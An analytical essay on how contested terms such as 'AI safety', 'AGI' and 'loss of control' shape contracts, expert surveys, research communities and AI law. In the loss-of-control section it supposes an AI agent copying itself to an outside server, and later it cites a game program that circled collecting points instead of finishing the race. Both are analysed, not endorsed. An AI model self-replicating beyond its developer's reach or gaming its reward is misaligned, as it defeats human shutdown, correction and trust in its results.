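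In English, "safety" usually suggests protection from accidents, and "security" suggests protection from enemies. In 2023, "safety" was an attractive word to have in a government institute's name, but by 2025 some American officials associated it with censorship. The new names may have followed changes in policy instead of causing them, but the officials clearly thought the words mattered.

The British institute's work changed less than its name. It continued to study how people might lose control of AI, a traditional AI safety subject, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research. According to IISD, a think tank, the AI Security Institute also houses the team that supports the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science for governments.

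The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute is hard to express in Chinese, because the word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. It appears in the ordinary terms for food safety and national security, and 人工智能安全研究所 can translate both names of the institute. A Chinese national framework from 2024 has the official English title *AI Safety Governance Framework*, although it covers the theft of models as well as bias and unreliable answers. Chinese speakers can add other words to separate accidents from attacks, but they don't have to. British and Chinese officials who agree to cooperate on AI 安全 may therefore have different problems in mind.

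### "Loss of control"

Gallie's account covers concepts that name an achievement, so it does not directly fit "loss of control", which expresses alarm. Control itself is an achievement, however, and it has several parts, including being able to direct a system, correct it and switch it off. People who rank these parts differently will disagree about when someone has lost control.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official definitions of loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines it as a situation in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining ...".

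Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, divides loss-of-control events into three grades of severity, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises. "Deviation" causes harm too small to have national consequences. "Bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that people can contain with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control much more broadly, as the ability to set goals and achieve them.

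Suppose an AI agent copies itself to an outside server. Its developer knows how to trace the copies but needs three days to delete them, and the clean-up costs $1 million. The developer cannot reliably shut the system down, so the incident fits the EU definition. It does not fit the 2025 report's definition, because the developer always has a clear path to regaining control. Apollo would call it a deviation. Under the goal-based definition, the developer loses some control for three days.

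Suppose an app keeps millions of people scrolling when they meant to go to sleep. They can delete it whenever they like, and its owner can switch it off, so neither official definition applies. But the users are failing to meet a goal they set themselves, which could count as a loss of control under the goal-based definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* accepts this kind of result and holds that the potential for such losses has long existed.

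The official wording may also be changing. The security association ASIS summarised the 2026 report as covering systems beyond anyone's control, where regaining control could be expensive or impossible. If the summary is accurate, the phrase now includes some systems that people could bring back under control, but only at great expense.

A policy specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called loss of control "poorly defined to date". This vagueness can be useful to both campaigners and companies. A campaigner can apply the term to minor incidents even though it makes many people think of extinction, while a company can reserve it for a disaster that has never happened. Companies that sign the EU code must assess the risk of losing control, so a broader definition also gives them more work.

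### What depended on "AGI"

Commercial rights can depend on how AGI is defined. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI insisted that it would regain exclusive rights to its technology once it achieved AGI. But the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter left a lot of room for legal dispute.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would reportedly achieve AGI only when its systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits due to them, about $100 billion. A dollar figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it has little to do with intelligence. A very popular entertainment app might meet this definition even though an AI that cured cancer for free would not. Someone would also have to judge whether the systems were able to earn the money before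 they had done so.

Nolan (2025) reported in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, based on one impressive model. OpenAI (2025) then announced a new agreement that required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration. The announcement neither defined AGI nor named the experts. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced another agreement, which replaced most of the terms that had depended on AGI.

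| | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, but not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a limit |

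Reuters put OpenAI's payments at about 20 per cent of its revenue, so a decision by the panel would eventually have saved it about $2 billion on every $10 billion of annual revenue. Under the new agreement, OpenAI makes the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported this. But the immediate reason for the new talks was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, not a quarrel about AGI.

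AGI may still be a term in another contract. In February 2026 Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion, of which $35 billion would come later. According to GeekWire, Amazon could have to pay the rest if OpenAI reached an undisclosed milestone, which some journalists guessed was AGI. Altman said that "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the journalists were wrong, but Altman's statement does not rule out a deal that requires payment when AGI is reached. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reported that Amazon had invested the full amount by the end of July, but did not explain why. Amazon was free to invest early, so the payment does not show that OpenAI had reached any milestone.

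High stakes can also encourage people to be precise. Catastrophe bonds pay insurers after a disaster. Reuters describes how, after a 2008 hurricane, investors fought for five years over what one bond covered. Payouts now more often depend on something easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy experimental drugs likewise promise extra payments if a regulator approves the drug by a certain date.

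OpenAI and Microsoft did something similar when they replaced AGI with dates and a limit on payments, though they still did not agree on what AGI is. They could drop the word because only two companies had to accept the new terms. Thousands of researchers, companies and officials use "AI safety", and no single negotiation could end their arguments about it.

### What measurement could settle

The strongest objection to this pessimism is that scientists have settled the definitions of disputed terms before. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. Since 2019 scientists have defined the kilogram by a physical constant instead of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Meteorologists call an Atlantic tropical storm a hurricane once its sustained winds reach 119 kilometres an hour, although winds of 118 are about as dangerous. AI researchers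 could accept arbitrary thresholds too.

These conventions worked partly because people could accept them without changing much of what they did. Scientists chose the new definition of the kilogram so that nobody's scales needed changing. Astronomers who disliked the vote on Pluto could keep studying it as before. Scientists also largely accept common methods for choosing between rival theories, as Gallie pointed out, whereas people who dispute what democracy is have no such methods.

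Definitions from other industries do not always transfer to AI. Airline pilots learn to recognise a loss of control partly by measurable signs, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees. Apollo's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) examined definitions from defence, aviation and nuclear power, but found none that policymakers could use for AI. One reason may be that engineers know how an airliner should normally fly, but nobody has agreed on the normal range of behaviour for an AI system that does thousands of different tasks.

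Still, measurement could settle more than the pessimistic argument implies.

| Term | What people could fix by convention | What they would still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | An amount of computation used in training | Whether the models above the line are the dangerous ones |
| AGI | The tasks, the pass mark and the people to compare AI with | Which human abilities matter most |
| Transformative AI | A rate of economic growth | Whether a shift in military power should count |
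| Loss of control | How long a developer may take to shut a system down | Whether people have lost control of a system they could switch off but never do |
| AI security | A list of attacks to defend against | Whether accidents deserve as much money |
| AI safety | A list of topics for one grant or institute | Which harms matter most, and who should decide |

A convention would be almost enough to settle the meaning of "frontier AI" in the computing sense, because the remaining dispute is about danger, which people can study separately. A convention would also be enough for a forecast of AGI, where participants only need to know what they are predicting. An incident database could define loss of control by how long a shutdown takes, as long as its users did not treat that number as a full account of human control.

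"AI safety" is different because people mostly disagree about which harms the term should cover. The British government could decide that its institute would not work on bias, but that gave researchers who study bias no reason to accept that their subject was unrelated to safety.

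## What unclear terms cost research

Forecasters can work with an arbitrary definition as long as everyone uses the same one. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress at length. It then reported its experts' probability of rapid progress, although it had never asked them for one.

### One question in three versions

The mistake concerned the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's white paper on the early results, put the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 23 per cent. Karger and colleagues later gave economists essentially the same scenarios.

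Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the experts had predicted each scenario's share of votes, not its probability. The institute had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, in which a candidate predicted to get 55 per cent of the vote may have an 80 or 90 per cent chance of winning. A footnote in the white paper added to the confusion by describing the figure as the probability that panellists would choose the scenario.

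The answers can be far apart. Suppose Ana trusts the panel, but not completely, and thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that progress will be rapid. She thinks that if progress is rapid, "rapid" has a 90 per cent chance of winning the vote, and she expects 86 panellists in 100 to choose it. If progress is not rapid, she thinks "rapid" still has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and she expects 20 panellists in 100 to choose it.

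| Question | Calculation | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to win the panel's vote? | 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 0.23 × 86 + 0.77 × 20 | 35% |

The last answer also depends on how the institute scores forecasts. It penalises the square of the error, so Ana does best by giving the average of the outcomes she expects, 35 per cent. If it penalised the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20 per cent, the more likely of the two outcomes.

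The calculation also works in reverse. If Ben expects the panel to vote as Ana does and answers the institute's actual question with 23 per cent, he must think rapid progress only about 5 per cent likely, because 0.05 × 86 + 0.95 × 20 is roughly 23. The published figure could therefore come from people who consider rapid progress a serious possibility or from people who almost rule it out.

The institute's researchers asked about votes so that they could score the forecasts. In 2030 people may well disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes. The researchers also argued that a stubborn panellist who would call any outcome "rapid" can still usefully predict how everyone else will vote. These are good reasons to ask about the vote, but not to leave out the direct question. An answer of 50 per cent could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress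 is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random.

One of the researchers also replied that the white paper had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. That is fair, although the institute had used the 23 per cent figure to contrast its experts with the heads of AI companies. Bouchard credits another forum writer, titotal, with persuading the institute that it had made an error. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the white paper, which now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid".

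The correction makes the description match the question, but it cannot show which question people thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it, and others probably misread it too, because the scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in the panel's eighth wave, it asked for a probability instead of a share of votes.

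Bouchard originally complained about the scenarios themselves, because the slow one already included AI that could do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, and participants had no option for less progress. One of the white paper's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Someone who expected AI to stagnate and someone who expected several years of steady improvement could therefore both predict votes for "slow".

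### Tasks and occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, contains a larger discrepancy. It asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when machines would outperform people at everything. The survey avoided the term "AGI" and randomly gave participants one of two questions. One group predicted when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other predicted the same for every *occupation*. Both groups read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

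The forecasts put full automation of occupations later than full automation of tasks. Yet an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The table gives the year by which each group's combined forecast reached a 50 per cent chance.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
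| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues produced these dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Their method did not create the gap, which also appears in the raw answers listed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). Among participants who estimated the chance of full automation within 20 years, the median estimate was 30 per cent for tasks and 2 per cent for occupations.

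The survey cannot give a single date by which AI researchers expect machines to surpass people, because the date moves by about 70 years with the wording of the question. The groups were random, so this gap does not come from a disagreement between two kinds of researcher. It also does not show that any individual held contradictory beliefs, because each person answered only one of the questions.

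The gap also doesn't isolate the effect of one word, because the questions differed in other ways. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, participants considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. The tasks group first considered four tasks from a list of 39, most of which researchers expected AI to manage within ten years.

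Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), suggests two misreadings. Participants may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have predicted when employers would replace people, although they were told to ignore adoption. The second is plausible because specialists have made the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, wrongly states that the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as capability.

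A former employee of AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, went through the explanations in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* and found none fully satisfactory. The writer's best guess was that the gap is somehow related to what people imagine a "task" to be. They may think of a task as narrow and well specified, while a job also includes vague responsibilities. If so, the participants did not consider an occupation a bundle of tasks, and their answers are consistent. Asking the same people both questions would help test this, because anyone who gave different dates could explain why.

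Some of the instability comes from how the question was asked, and better terms could not have removed it. Half of the participants estimated the year in which the chance would reach a certain level, and the other half estimated the chance by a certain year. For the tasks question, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second, although both used the same definition.

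Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported a date for full automation, of which six gave only the tasks result and one gave both results. The sample is small, but it suggests that many people learned that AI researchers expected human-level machines by 2047 without learning that a similar question had produced 2116. To address this, Adamczewski pooled the answers, which gives 2073. A single figure stops people from choosing the date they prefer, but 2073 is not a forecast of either event if the two groups were imagining different ones.

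The dates are now mainly of historical interest, since participants answered in October 2023. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and its leader, Katja Grace, wrote in the organization's *FAQ*, published in October 2025, that results were coming soon. However, the review from April 2026 still treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

### Results that do not add up

Even an awkward question is useful if researchers keep its wording the same. Grace and colleagues barely changed their wording between 2022 and 2023, so they could tell that the expected dates had moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Researchers can't track changes this way when they compare surveys with different definitions.

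Suppose a 2020 survey finds that experts expect AI to beat everyone at everything by 2060, and a 2024 survey finds that they expect AI to beat the average worker at most things by 2045. A chart of "expert forecasts of human-level AI" that combined them would show the date moving 15 years closer, even if no expert had changed their mind.

Real surveys use the abbreviation HLMI for different things. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used it for "human-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that together could do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Grace and colleagues use it for "high-level machine intelligence", which must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone searching for forecasts of HLMI would find both. In 2015 AI Impacts summarised twelve older surveys by treating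 "a few slightly different meanings" of human-level AI as one. That may have been the only way to get an overview of so little data, but it makes it impossible to tell how much of the spread between surveys came from disagreement rather than different definitions.

The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions about the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. At one point, its users' median forecasts were September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. The three-year gap is informative because readers can look up what each question requires.

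### Two research communities

Different words may also divide researchers who could help one another. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety or ethics. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442.

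Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as pure safety if it contained only safety terms, pure ethics if it contained only ethics terms, and mixed if it contained both. The first two categories were almost equal in size, and only 9.5 per cent of papers were mixed. They then built a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, linking any two who had co-written one.

Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of links joined people in the same community. With two groups of similar size, random pairing would give about 50 per cent, so the separation looks large, but the figure needs careful interpretation.

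One is that it covers only two groups, although 51 per cent of the people in the network had used both kinds of term. The published numbers make this clear. Safety researchers had 73.5 per cent of their links with their own side, and ethics researchers had 68.2 per cent. For every link between the communities there were therefore 73.5/26.5 = 2.77 links within safety and 68.2/31.8 = 2.14 within ethics, and

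(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1 per cent,

which leaves no room for a third group. The study presumably assigned people with mixed records to the side they leaned towards. Under the strict definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because that paper would have to be pure safety and pure ethics at once.

The other problem is that co-authors tend to get the same label automatically. If two people have written only two papers, and wrote both together, their labels must match. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, and found the real network far more divided than the shuffled ones. But shuffling also removes this automatic matching, so we can't tell from the check how much of the 83.1 per cent reflects a real preference for one's own side.

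Another test counted how many pairs of researchers a chain of co-authors could connect.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five links, 16.9 per cent of mixed pairs (one safety researcher and one ethics researcher) were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random, which supports the idea of a divide. But pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be connected than mixed pairs, so part of the distance comes from ethics researchers being scattered. At seven links, the difference between mixed pairs and the average for pairs within a community was no longer statistically significant.

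Roytburg and Miller also stress that the connections between the communities depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities. With random labels the figure was 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration would exist in any network with a few very prolific authors, regardless of how its members used words.

The study therefore shows that few papers combine the two vocabularies and that researchers co-author less often across the divide than within it. Roytburg and Miller did not count citations, so the study does not show that the communities ignore each other's work. The conferences are also mostly technical, so the results may not apply to governance research. "AI governance" was one of the ethics terms, so a paper on governing existential risk would probably have counted as mixed.

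### Whether vocabulary keeps them apart

Roytburg and Miller used vocabulary to sort the papers, so their results cannot show whether vocabulary causes the separation. If every safety researcher began to write "accountability" instead of "oversight", the measured divide would shrink even if nobody had started working with new colleagues.

Using different words for the same problem could keep researchers apart. Ethics researchers write about "transparency" and safety researchers about "interpretability", and both want to know why a model produces a given output. Someone who searches for only one of the words will miss papers that use the other, and may spend a year building a tool that already exists. Roytburg and Miller think each community's tools could help the other, for example if people who audit software for bias used methods that safety researchers developed for looking inside models.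 But they did not look for duplicated projects, so their study gives no estimate of how much work this wastes.

Other causes seem more important. The safety and ethics communities have separate conferences, funders and university departments. They also disagree about whether present harms or future catastrophes should come first, and some engineers find calls for justice too vague to build into a model. Agreed definitions would not change any of this. Both communities already use the word "alignment", but sharing it has not brought them together. Safety researchers mostly treat it as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as a question of whose values a system serves.

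Vocabulary therefore probably reflects the separation more than it causes it, though it may prolong the separation. A better test would be to follow researchers over time and see whether they start using the other community's terms before or after they find collaborators there.

### When loose terms help

Vague terms also have benefits, particularly for a young field. The term "AI safety" can attract both a student who worries about extinction and one who worries about faulty medical software. If researchers had insisted on a precise definition first, one of those students might never have joined the field.

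The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer gave the classic account of this kind of cooperation in 1989. They studied the early decades of a natural history museum at Berkeley, where professional biologists relied on amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators. A biologist might want evidence for a theory of evolution, while a trapper wanted to be paid and an amateur wanted to preserve California's wildlife. They could work together despite these different aims because they shared what Star and Griesemer called *boundary objects*, such as specimens and maps. Each group could use these objects for its own purposes, but the objects stayed similar enough across groups for everyone to recognise them.

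A broad term such as "AI safety" can likewise bring people to the same conference without getting them to work on the same problem. Roytburg and Miller praise the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI for bringing the safety and ethics communities together, but they note that its call for papers still tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks.

The museum relied on strict standards as well as loose understandings. Its director required collectors to preserve specimens in a standard way and to record where and when they found each one. Trappers did not have to share the biologists' theory, but the biologists had little use for a skin without a location. AI researchers can likewise recruit colleagues, organise conferences and share funders while they disagree about what "AI safety" or "AGI" means. But they need a much stricter definition when they ask hundreds of people for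 a forecast or compare the answers with someone else's.

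## What unclear terms cost policy

Laws need stricter definitions than surveys do, because a company that meets a legal definition may have to pay for tests or withdraw a product. Most statutes define their main terms, and these definitions determine which companies and products the statute covers. Courts usually use a word's ordinary meaning only when the statute doesn't define it. Otherwise, judges generally have to follow the statute's definition, even if the result defeats the law's purpose.

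When Congress passed the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, it expected digital tape to become the standard and wanted the price of digital recorders to include music royalties. But the Act's definition of a "digital musical recording" left out music on computer hard drives. The record industry later sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied songs from a computer, and lost. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, the court said its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act" but found the wording too plain to read any other way.

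### Six requirements for a legal definition

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, drew up six requirements from EU law, US law and good drafting practice. Most of the examples in the table are his.

| A legal definition should | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Not cover too much | "Software that pursues goals" includes chess programs |
| Not cover too little | "Software that achieves its goals" excludes a self-driving car that fails to notice pedestrians |
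| Be precise | "Software that acts rationally" does not specify how often it must choose the best action |
| Be understandable to non-experts | "Artificial intelligence" makes many people think of robots in films |
| Be practicable, so that a court can apply it with little effort | A judge would have to run a conversation test on every disputed system |
| Be flexible enough to survive technical progress | A list of today's training methods may omit those of 2030 |

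Precision and flexibility often conflict in legal definitions. Suppose a law covers systems that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. An engineer can easily check whether a system uses it, but the law wouldn't cover systems built with another method that has the same dangers. A broader definition, such as "any method by which software learns from experience", would last longer, but a company might have to ask a lawyer whether its spam filter counts. Schuett notes this trade-off for all definitions based on technical methods.

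He concluded that existing definitions of AI are flexible but far too broad and vague for deciding which systems a law covers. He thought "AI" was close to the vaguest term a law could use, and that leaving it to judges would only give them the same problem, even though courts cope with vague words in other laws. He advised lawmakers to name the methods, uses and abilities that create a risk, and to combine them. For example, a law could cover police facial recognition that relies on supervised learning (training on labelled examples).

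This advice is harder to follow for future systems. Schuett doubted that any definition of general intelligence would be precise enough, so he suggested regulating abilities that might lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement. He defined this as an agent's ability to "iteratively improve its own performance". That definition excludes a model that writes most of the code for its successor, because the model has not improved its own performance, yet lawmakers worried about self-improving AI would presumably want to cover it.

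### Rules that miss their target

Lawmakers often cannot measure what they care about, so they regulate a proxy, something that is easier to observe and usually correlates with it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses "governance misspecification" for cases in which the proxy fails and the rule no longer serves its purpose. The idea comes from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points instead of winning. The program drove in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race.

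In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of high-performance computers, which other countries could use to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Its proxy was speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second. The limit was 195 in 1991, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government had to raise it six times:

| Year | Limit (millions of operations per second) |
|---|---|
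| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000, then 85,000 |

The final limit was about 436 times the first, so it had doubled roughly once a year. The government raised it each time because foreign buyers could get fast computers elsewhere. But higher limits could not solve the problem that arose in the late 1990s, when engineers learned to link many ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. After that, a country could build a powerful machine from parts that were each below any sensible limit. The government still kept the same measure until 2006.

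The wording of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 left a loophole for some nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down on their target before completing a circuit. On the usual interpretation, an object that has not circled the Earth is not in orbit, so the missiles complied with the treaty. They also avoided America's early-warning radar, so the United States had to improve its warning systems. In 1979 the two countries agreed to a ban that named "fractional orbital missiles".

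### Computation as a proxy for danger

Several AI laws use the number of calculations used to train a model as a proxy for its abilities. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a lower figure to decide which models are general-purpose. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶.

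| Rule | Line | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³, if the model can produce language, or images or video from text | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose AI, and its provider must document it |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the provider must assess and reduce it |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The model is a frontier model, with the most duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
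| New York's RAISE Act, with the amendments agreed in December 2025 | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's, with the same revenue line |

Three imaginary models show how the rules differ. The last is the specialised biology program from the earlier test cases.

| Model | Calculations | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot from a company with revenue of $2 billion | 3 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
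| Chatbot from a start-up with revenue of $40 million | 2 × 10²⁶ | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model, but the start-up avoids the heaviest duties |
| Virus designer | 5 × 10²² | Below both lines | Not a frontier model |

The first company might reasonably tell California officials that it has no frontier models while it prepares a risk assessment for the EU. The virus designer is below every threshold in the table. It would also have been below the lower threshold of 10²³ operations that President Biden's 2023 executive order, later revoked by President Trump, set for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

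New York's law originally differed more from California's. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a computing cost above $100 million. A model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ calculations for $80 million would have been a frontier model in California but not in New York.

Thresholds also go out of date, because computing gets cheaper and developers learn to do more with less of it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Suppose training a model with a dangerous hacking ability now takes 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, and the requirement halves every year. After two years it is 5 × 10²⁵, below California's threshold. After five it is about 6 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Both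 thresholds would then miss some dangerous models. They would also cover more harmless ones, because cheaper chips let more companies train models above them.

The best argument for thresholds is that developers can apply them before training begins. A company can estimate its computation when planning a training run, but it can only test for dangerous abilities once it has a model. Similarly, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to obey and enforce than an order to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* accepts that Biden's order almost certainly needed a threshold of this kind to work.

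Governments can also update the numbers. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold and designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and SB 53 requires a state department to review California's definitions every year. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department banned exports to China of chips that Nvidia had redesigned to comply with an October 2022 rule, and waived the usual 30-day wait. But American agencies normally have to consult the public before changing a rule, and many treat required reviews as a formality. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* therefore also recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts can interpret the proxy according to that purpose.

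These arguments justify using a computation threshold to decide which developers must test their models, but not treating models below it as safe. A legislature worried about engineered viruses would need a separate rule for specialised biology programs.

### A voluntary framework or a licence?

In 2026 the US government chose a test of ability instead. On 2 June, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order directing the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking and other cyber abilities. Officials would design a "voluntary framework" under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" received it. The order states that the section containing these measures does not authorise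 mandatory licensing.

Some news reports misread even the 30 days as a review before a model's public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no date for public release. If a developer plans to give trusted partners a model on 1 July and everyone else on 1 October, the government's 30 days start on 1 June.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June. The news site Axios reported on 8 July that the government had approved a broad launch.

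The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes it as involuntary approval before release. By contrast, TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* quotes Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, who welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach". Espinel was judging the text of the order, while the two think tanks were also judging what officials did after Trump signed it.

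Chalmers's method helps here. With "voluntary" and "licensing" banned, two claims can replace them.

The order does not make it illegal to release a new model without permission. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a rule without authority from Congress. Both sides can accept this.

Developers wait for the government's approval because they fear what it will do if they don't. Someone can accept this and still call the framework voluntary, meaning that no law requires it, so to that extent the dispute is about what "voluntary" means.

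The facts behind the second claim are still in dispute. There is good evidence that OpenAI waited for approval once, but weaker evidence that every developer now has to. Altman called the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news", so OpenAI probably would not have chosen it unprompted, but that does not show what would have happened if the company had refused. Anthropic's case does not show this either, because the government did not finish the framework until August and so cannot have punished Anthropic in June for staying out of it. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government's response to a company that released a covered model without waiting would be a better test.

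Export controls usually work by requiring a licence to export something. The order's disclaimer applies only to its own section, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using its separate power over exports. An official could truthfully say that the framework contains no licensing while Anthropic faced a legally binding restriction.

The two sides also disagree about who should hold this power. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional veto. Just Security is more concerned that leading companies will help write the rules and use "trusted partner" status to keep out competitors. Someone could support a licensing law and still object to the present arrangement for either reason.

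People expect a licensing system to publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and allow appeals. A voluntary scheme seems to need none of these, because a company can supposedly leave. The dispute is therefore partly about which word to use, and translating between the two meanings would not end it.

The secrecy makes the argument harder to settle. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported from unnamed sources that the framework would not cover models whose weights anyone can download. If so, the framework could treat two models with the same hacking ability differently because of how their developers release them. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as an open question which models the framework covers.

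### How definitions steer advice

Definitions also influence the advice officials receive before they write a rule. Krafft and colleagues warned in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2020) that policymakers favour defining AI by comparison with humans, which suits hypothetical future machines better than software already in use.

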